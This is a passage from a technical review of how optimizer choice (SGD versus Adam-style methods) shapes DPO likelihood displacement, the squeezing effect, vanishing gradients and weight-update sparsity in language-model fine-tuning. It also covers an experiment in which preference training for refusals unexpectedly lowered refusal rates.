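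c a · (a − b) = c(‖a‖² − a · b),

where c = βσ(−βΔ) is positive. The preferred answer becomes less likely when a · b is larger than ‖a‖². This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and b to be longer than a.

In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) derived the same condition for a single SGD step. When they trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO, the preferred answer's probability rose slowly and then fell, as ‖a‖² − a · b went from positive to negative. They also claim that the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' probabilities always grows, but this is true only of their log-probabilities. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, while that of "No" could fall by at most 0.01, so the difference shrank.

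For one-token answers, similarity depends partly on the output layer, which has one row of weights per token. The more closely the rows for the preferred and rejected tokens align, the more probability the preferred token tends to lose. Probability moves towards tokens whose rows align with the difference between those two rows, which can include tokens with the opposite meaning. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, though by step 25 most of the probability had moved to other spellings of "no".

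For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. To compute it, they sum the vectors for each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Preferred answers always lost more log-probability in the groups with higher scores.

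### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests. Each model generated two answers to every request. A refusal counted as better than compliance, and a reward model ranked two answers of the same kind. Because the models already refused often, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests.

After one pass over the data, Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8% of the training requests, down from 80.5%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. The table shows how much the log-probability of the preferred answers changed with different data or losses.

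| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO plus a term that rewards the preferred answer directly | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Filtering the pairs prevented the drop in refusals better than the extra loss term did, even though the preferred answers still became less likely. Displacement is therefore harmful only when the probability moves to harmful answers, not when it moves to other refusals.

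All of these runs used RMSProp, an adaptive optimizer, so the danger is not limited to SGD. The refusal training took only about 12 steps, and RMSProp's first step is a sign step. At PyTorch's default settings, that step is ten times the learning rate, because the running average of squared gradients starts at zero and RMSProp doesn't correct for this. Such training is far from gradient flow, but the similarity score derived from gradient flow still ranked the data correctly.

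Razin and colleagues justify gradient flow by noting that fine-tuning uses small learning rates. That is a good reason to replace SGD with gradient flow, but not to replace RMSProp or Adam with it, because they rescale each weight's gradient however small the learning rate is.

Later studies have found displacement in other settings. *ACPO* (2026) reports that in a model trained on images and text, the preferred answers briefly gained probability and then lost it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that training pairs can also interfere with one another. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) sets the optimizer aside and studies the best possible solution of the loss. It proves a condition that a DPO-like loss must meet to avoid displacement at that solution, but a short training run may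 stop far from it.

### The formula with a preconditioner

The extension to adaptive optimizers is a new calculation. With a preconditioner D, and without momentum or weight decay, a step on one pair changes the preferred answer's log-probability by about

ηc aᵀD(a − b).

To first order, the margin changes by ηc(a − b)ᵀD(a − b), which is never negative when D has positive diagonal entries, so the guarantee that the margin grows still holds. The condition for displacement changes, and the preferred answer now loses probability when aᵀDb is larger than aᵀDa.

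In an invented example, let the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities be a = (1, 1.2) and b = (0, 1.7), so a − b = (1, −0.5). An SGD step along a − b changes the preferred answer's log-probability by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 times the step scale. A sign step moves along (1, −1) and changes it by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 times the step scale. The rejected answer's log-probability falls by 0.85 with SGD and 1.7 with the sign step, so the margin grows in both cases, but only the sign step causes displacement, because it makes the preferred answer less likely.

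The opposite can also happen. With a = (1, 0.8) and b = (0.5, 1.8), SGD lowers the preferred answer's log-probability by 0.3, while a sign step raises it by 0.2. So neither optimizer is always safer. In a real batch, many pairs jointly determine D.

Some safeguards derived for SGD lose their guarantee under Adam. Under SGD, the preferred answer can't lose probability if its gradient a is at least as long as the rejected answer's gradient b, so Jian and colleagues add a penalty when b is longer. But if a = (1, 1.2) and b = (0.2, 1.3), then a is longer, and SGD raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 0.68, while a sign step lowers it by 0.2. To keep the guarantee for a fixed preconditioner D, the penalty would have to compare aᵀDa with bᵀDb.

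A direct test would train the same model on the same preference pairs with SGD and Adam until the margins matched, then compare the probabilities of the preferred answers. *Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026) compared optimizers for DPO on Mistral-7B. Muon averaged 59.59 across six benchmarks and AdamW averaged 57.59. But those benchmarks measure knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, and a model can do well on them while the preferred answers become less likely.

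### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) traces the problem to the part of DPO that lowers the probability of the rejected answer. In its analysis, one step of gradient descent on one example changes the log-probabilities of another answer by approximately −ηAKG, where η is the learning rate. G is the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the target. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly the two examples influence each other. A converts changes in token scores into changes in log-probabilities. To extend the analysis to many steps, the paper assumes that the relative influence of examples on each other stays fairly stable.

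The optimizer affects only K in this formula. The formula still works with a fixed preconditioner, which goes between the two sets of gradients that make up K. Adam's preconditioner D depends on earlier batches, so the assumption of stable influence is less secure. The formula fails for a sign step because the step is not proportional to G. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same gradient-descent formula to study models that refuse harmless requests, so its analysis has the same limitation.

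Ren and Sutherland proved that lowering an unlikely token's probability can also lower the probabilities of most other tokens, because the probability moves to the token that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. Their proof covers a model in which training changes only the output layer. In that model, an SGD step against the rejected token raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability.

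Suppose the most likely token has probability 0.90, the preferred token 0.05, a third token 0.04 and the rejected token 0.01. An SGD step that lowers the rejected token to 0.0016 raises the most likely token to 0.958 and lowers the preferred token to 0.023. A sign step that lowers the rejected token by the same amount raises the scores of all the other tokens equally, so their probabilities keep the same proportions and the preferred token rises slightly, to 0.0504. In this simple model, the squeezing effect disappears under sign steps, except for tokens whose gradients are so small that ε matters.

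This result, which is not in Ren and Sutherland's paper, doesn't show that Adam prevents squeezing in language models, because training also changes the context vector that the output layer reads. When one token is much more likely than the rest, the gradient pushes this vector towards that token's row in the output layer's weight matrix and away from the rejected token's row. Adam rescales this push but doesn't remove it.

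Razin and colleagues also showed that squeezing can't fully explain displacement. If only the output layer is trained, on a single pair of one-token answers, the gradients for all other tokens cancel. The preferred token's score rises and the rejected token's score falls, so the preferred token must gain probability. This guarantee also holds for Adam and Muon without weight decay, because they too raise the preferred token's score and lower the rejected token's. Displacement therefore requires another factor, such as a context vector that changes during training or longer answers whose contexts differ.

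Ren and Sutherland found that in real DPO training, none of the answers they tracked became more likely, including the preferred ones. The preferred answers rarely lost probability during supervised fine-tuning, but longer supervised fine-tuning made the fall during later DPO training worse. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extended the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

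Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how DPO changed the probabilities of Pythia-410M's outputs. The preferred answers lost 11.90 in log-probability and the rejected ones lost 26.35, while the model's most likely outputs gained 5.85. Their remedy weakens the push against a rejected answer when it is already unlikely. With it, the preferred answers gained between 1.2 and 1.3. Adam's rescaling doesn't simply undo the remedy, because the remedy changes how strongly training pushes on one answer relative to the other.

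Other evidence shows that the update rule can change squeezing while the loss stays the same. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that computes each gradient at a slightly shifted point in weight space. The paper's theory, which also keeps the internal features fixed, predicts that shifts in one direction reduce squeezing and those in the other make it worse. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the method raised the probability of preferred answers and stopped the most likely answers from gaining probability. The paper compares this method with ordinary training, so the result doesn't show how SGD differs from Adam.

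### Small gradients in DPO

The constant β is usually described as controlling how far DPO lets the model move from the reference model, with smaller values allowing more movement. Kruzhilov (2026) shows in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that β also scales the gradient. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which equals −β/2 at the start of training, so under SGD a smaller β makes the first steps smaller.

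Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B with SGD at a fixed learning rate and measured the KL divergence from the reference model. It was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but the model barely moved at the smallest values. A simple model of this pattern assumes that training stops once the slope falls below some tolerance τ. The final margin is then

Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1),

which is largest when β is about 4.6τ. If β is below 2τ, training never gets started. Kruzhilov's estimate of τ was about 0.0006, so SGD stalls below a β of roughly 0.0012 and moves the model furthest near 0.0028. Both values are far below the usual 0.1.

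Adam cancels any constant factor that multiplies the whole loss, such as the initial β/2. This holds even with noisy gradients, because β scales the signal and the noise equally. The cancellation fails when gradients are so small that ε is no longer negligible. In Kruzhilov's runs, the average gradient per weight started at about 0.008β, which equals the default ε of 10⁻⁸ when β is around 10⁻⁶. As β is reduced, weights with below-average gradients slow down before it reaches that value. Kruzhilov found that training with AdamW also degraded at very small β.

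Adam is less able to cancel a slowdown that develops during training. As the margin grows, σ(−βΔ) shrinks and so does the gradient, but v falls more slowly. Suppose a weight's gradient is steady for 100 steps and then drops to a tenth of that. After another 100 steps with the default settings, Adam's step is about 0.14η, down from η. Over a short DPO run, Adam therefore slows down almost as much as SGD does.

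Kruzhilov's results also affect comparisons of SGD and Adam at matched loss. The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ, so two runs with different values of β can have nearly the same loss and very different margins. These comparisons should keep β fixed and report the margins.

### Vanishing gradients in reward-based training

Reinforcement learning can stall for a different reason. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the length of the expected gradient for one prompt is at most

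6Lγs^(2/3),

where L is the answer length, γ measures how sensitive the model's token scores are to its weights, and s is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers. If nearly every answer earns the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even when that reward is very low. The same is true of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, at the start of each of its iterations. A model that almost always complies with some type of harmful request may therefore be hard to correct this way, because it rarely produces a refusal to reward.

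Adam doesn't solve the problem of small gradients from prompts with small reward spread, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, not each prompt's share. If one prompt gives a weight a gradient of 1 and another gives it −0.001, Adam's update to that weight depends almost entirely on the first prompt. Adam could still help the second prompt through weights that the first doesn't affect. But the experiments in the 2023 paper used Adam, and training still had little effect on the rewards of prompts with small reward spread. Such prompts were common in three of the benchmark's seven datasets.

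Random sampling also limits how much Adam can help. In a simplified case, a weight's gradient is u when a sampled answer earns a reward, which happens with probability p, and zero otherwise. SGD's average step is proportional to p. Adam divides the mean gradient, pu, by its root-mean-square size, u√p, so its average step is about η√p, where η is the learning rate. Reducing p from 25% to 1% therefore slows SGD by a factor of 25, but Adam by a factor of only about 5. If rewards are so rare that Adam's running average of squared gradients decays between them, this approximation fails and Adam slows down further.

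Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and rewarding more varied answers all failed to fix the problem adequately. A short stage of supervised fine-tuning worked better because it gave the model some good answers to reinforce. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

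## Does reinforcement learning still change few weights when the optimizer changes?

Reinforcement learning appears to alter a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. Developers use both to teach refusals, so the difference may affect how well refusals survive later training. If reinforcement learning makes only small changes to a few weights, later training might easily undo the refusals it taught, but later reinforcement learning on mathematics or code might also leave earlier refusals intact. Both arguments rest on experiments with AdamW.

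### Three claims from AdamW runs

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after each stage of post-training. Reinforcement learning or preference training left between 68.5% and 96% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. The changed weights lay in nearly every weight matrix, and the changes had almost full rank. The share of weights that changed seemed to depend more on the data than on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. The paper doesn't name the optimizer, but *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attributes these updates to AdamW.

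In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim that reinforcement learning also avoids the principal directions of each weight matrix, the ones with the largest singular values. They used AdamW in their own runs and analysed public models. In Qwen3-8B, supervised fine-tuning rotated the principal directions and changed the singular values, while reinforcement learning hardly affected either.

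The third claim, from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), is that models forget less under reinforcement learning because they stay close to the starting policy, meaning the probabilities the original model gave to its possible answers. The paper's language-model experiments used AdamW for both kinds of training.

### SGD matches AdamW

In a 2026 study, Mukherjee and colleagues replaced AdamW in reinforcement learning where a program checks the answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 35,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, which rewards answers that beat the average of several attempts at the same problem. The table gives the mean score on six tests of mathematics and science, with answers limited to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

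| Model and answer limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

SGD did about as well as AdamW on the six tests. Many of the differences are too small to rank the optimizers, because two of the tests have only 30 questions each, and answering one more of those questions correctly raises the mean score by about 0.6 points.

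SGD had a clearer lead in programming. After Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 25,000 problems, its first-attempt success rate on test problems was 8.7 percentage points higher with SGD than with AdamW. In a longer run of 500 steps on puzzles that grew harder as the model improved, SGD scored slightly lower than AdamW, with 56.5 against 57.1, and 63.0 against 64.5 when answers were longer. Results under PPO were also broadly comparable, although on one mathematics test the smaller model scored 37.4 with SGD and 43.4 with AdamW.

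The comparison may favor SGD, because the researchers chose its learning rate of 0.1 after trying five values from 0.001 to 10, whereas they used a rate of 10⁻⁶ for AdamW in every run.

SGD also left far more weights unchanged. The rank measure below is based on the number of singular values needed to account for 99% of an update's squared size. The figures are probably percentages of full rank, since they barely differ between models with matrices of different sizes.

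| Training run | Unchanged, AdamW (%) | Unchanged, SGD (%) | Rank measure, AdamW | Rank measure, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 91.30 | 99.99 | 88.48 | 26.11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 91.09 | 99.94 | 87.79 | 24.30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 92.01 | 99.94 | 87.87 | 23.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, puzzles | 86.69 | 99.84 | 86.99 | 25.58 |

Adding momentum to SGD barely changed either measure. RMSProp, which rescales each weight's step but has no momentum, left about 86% of weights unchanged in the mathematics runs. The rescaling, rather than the momentum, therefore makes Adam's updates denser.

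The low rank may result partly from how few weights change. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 0.01% of the entries is about 1,700, and a matrix with that many nonzero entries has a rank of at most 1,700, or 41% of the maximum.

### What counts as a changed weight

These counts depend heavily on how precisely the computer stores each weight. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. During training, the optimizer usually updates a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, and the model computes with a copy rounded to bfloat16.

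*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) shows that a step smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is usually lost when the weight is rounded. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Adam would need about 78 full-sized steps in the same direction to move the weight that far. The small steps accumulate in the higher-precision copy of the weight, so the rounded weight may change later. In the paper's experiments with Adam, about 99% of the gradients were nonzero, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next.

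Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, counted the changes per step at four levels of precision while training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO:

| Format | Weights changed per step (%) |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 2.43 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 0.61 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 0.07 |

Over a whole run, more weights change by enough to survive rounding. Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of bfloat16 weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of this sparsity. Shenfeld and colleagues removed it completely by training in 32-bit precision, and the models performed identically. Reinforcement learning therefore makes small changes, many of which rounding hides, and it doesn't need to leave most weights unchanged. Developers typically use lower learning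 rates for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning, so comparing their public models partly compares learning rates.

Both studies by Mukherjee and colleagues used a looser test, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 10⁻⁵. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a weight that doubles from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ would count as unchanged, although the two values are clearly distinct in bfloat16. When Mukherjee and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ in the 2025 study, the unchanged share fell from 80.8% to 52.5% for one model trained with PPO, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% for one trained with GRPO.

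The tolerance may account for much of the 99.99% figure. In an AdamW run from the 2026 study, most weights had a typical gradient size (√v) between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. At that size and a learning rate of 0.1, SGD would move a weight by 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per step. Over 270 steps, the total would be at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and much less if the steps partly cancelled. Most weights would then stay within the tolerance even if all of them had moved. This is a rough estimate because the gradients come from a different run, but it suggests that SGD moved nearly all weights very little rather than not at all.

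It is also unclear whether the 0.01% of weights that counted as changed account for all the learning. For AdamW, the 2025 study offers some evidence that the changed weights do. When the researchers retrained models and updated only those weights, the scores were as good or better. To test this for SGD, one could copy only the changed weights into the original model and see whether its scores improve as much.

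Rounding could also explain the finding about principal directions. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed "principal weights", the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each matrix, less often than expected by chance. These weights tend to be large, and a large weight needs a larger step before its stored value changes. The effect was stronger when small weights were excluded from this group, as would be expected if rounding were the cause.

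The stable singular values are better evidence because they reflect the size of the changes, not just their number. In one comparison, the models trained by the two methods also had similar mathematics scores. In another test, progress was slowest when only the principal half of the weights was trained. However, Zhu and colleagues used AdamW in all their own runs, and the 2026 study measured the rank of SGD's updates but not whether those updates avoid the principal directions.

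### Why SGD might be enough

Mukherjee and colleagues give two reasons why reinforcement learning might not need Adam. First, Adam's scaling factors, √v, vary less across weights in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. At step 50, their standard deviation was 2.29 × 10⁻⁷ in reinforcement learning and 5.11 × 10⁻⁶, about 22 times larger, in supervised fine-tuning. If √v were the same for every weight, Adam's rescaling would only change the overall learning rate.

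This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the standard deviation depends on the overall size of the gradients, which hardly affects Adam's steps. A more relevant measure is how much √v varies relative to its average, and the study's measurements show that it varies considerably. AdamW effectively multiplied most gradients by between 1 and 10, and some by as little as 0.1 or as much as 100. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the factor cannot exceed 100, so Adam was already updating the weights with the smallest gradients much as SGD would.

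The second reason concerns momentum. In supervised fine-tuning, the accumulated momentum and the new gradient had a cosine of 0.997, so they pointed almost the same way. In reinforcement learning, the cosine was −0.007. The researchers suggest that old gradients become misleading because the model keeps changing the data it trains on.

Sampling noise could produce the same result. If the noise in each gradient is ten times as large as the signal, the cosine between momentum and the next gradient is only about 0.04, even when the underlying problem doesn't change. Noise would also help explain SGD's success, since SGD does relatively well in pretraining when small batches make the gradients noisy. Repeating the measurement with much larger batches of answers from a fixed model would show how much of the effect is noise.

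### Closeness to the starting policy

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning with many settings for each. At similar scores on the new task, reinforcement learning better preserved the model's other abilities. Their explanation depends on what the model outputs rather than on how many weights changed.

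The best predictor of forgetting they found was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, the total size of the weight changes explained only 34%, and a version weighted by the Fisher information explained 58%.

Two further experiments support the explanation. Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels came from the correct policy closest to the original model. Reinforcement learning also kept its advantage when it trained only on correct answers. Training on the model's own answers therefore seems to matter more than penalizing wrong ones.

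Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem describes reinforcement learning as two repeated steps. The first discards the model's wrong answers, which gives the fully correct policy closest to its current one. The second fits the model to that policy. Under certain conditions, repeating these steps leads to the fully correct policy closest to the original model. The theorem does not assume SGD, but it requires each fit to be exact, or the errors to shrink fast enough. A single optimizer step doesn't generally meet that requirement, and they acknowledge that neural networks may not meet the other conditions either.

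An example that is not in their paper shows how the optimizer can matter. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two correct answers, A and B, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. The closest fully correct policy keeps the 3-to-1 ratio, giving A 0.75 and B 0.25. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the reward gradient is three times as large for A as for B, so SGD raises A's score faster. With small steps, the ratio reaches about 24 to 1 when the model is right 99% of the time. Steps that use only the gradient's sign raise both scores equally and keep the ratio at 3 to 1.

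In this example, the adaptive optimizer stays closer to the original model. With noisy gradients, Adam would probably fall between the two results. In a real network, the answers also share weights, so the example doesn't show which optimizer stays closer in practice.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that SGD's sparse updates may help explain why reinforcement learning causes little forgetting, but they measured neither forgetting nor safety. Changing few weights is weak evidence that a model has forgotten little or stayed safe. The 32-bit runs performed just as well without any sparsity, and in supervised fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues found that models trained with SGD forgot more than models that had learned equally well with other optimizers. Low-rank updates are not clearly safer either, since in Jason's experiments on emergent misalignment, flattening the spectrum of Adam's updates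 made models less misaligned.

The KL result is more useful, but it doesn't cover refusals either. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how close the model stayed to the original on prompts from the new task, and their tests of older abilities covered knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, following instructions and programming. A model could stay close to its original behaviour on mathematics problems while changing how it answers harmful requests. To find out whether SGD or AdamW better preserves safety training, researchers would need to train a model with each optimizer to the same reward, then measure refusals and KL divergence on harmful prompts.
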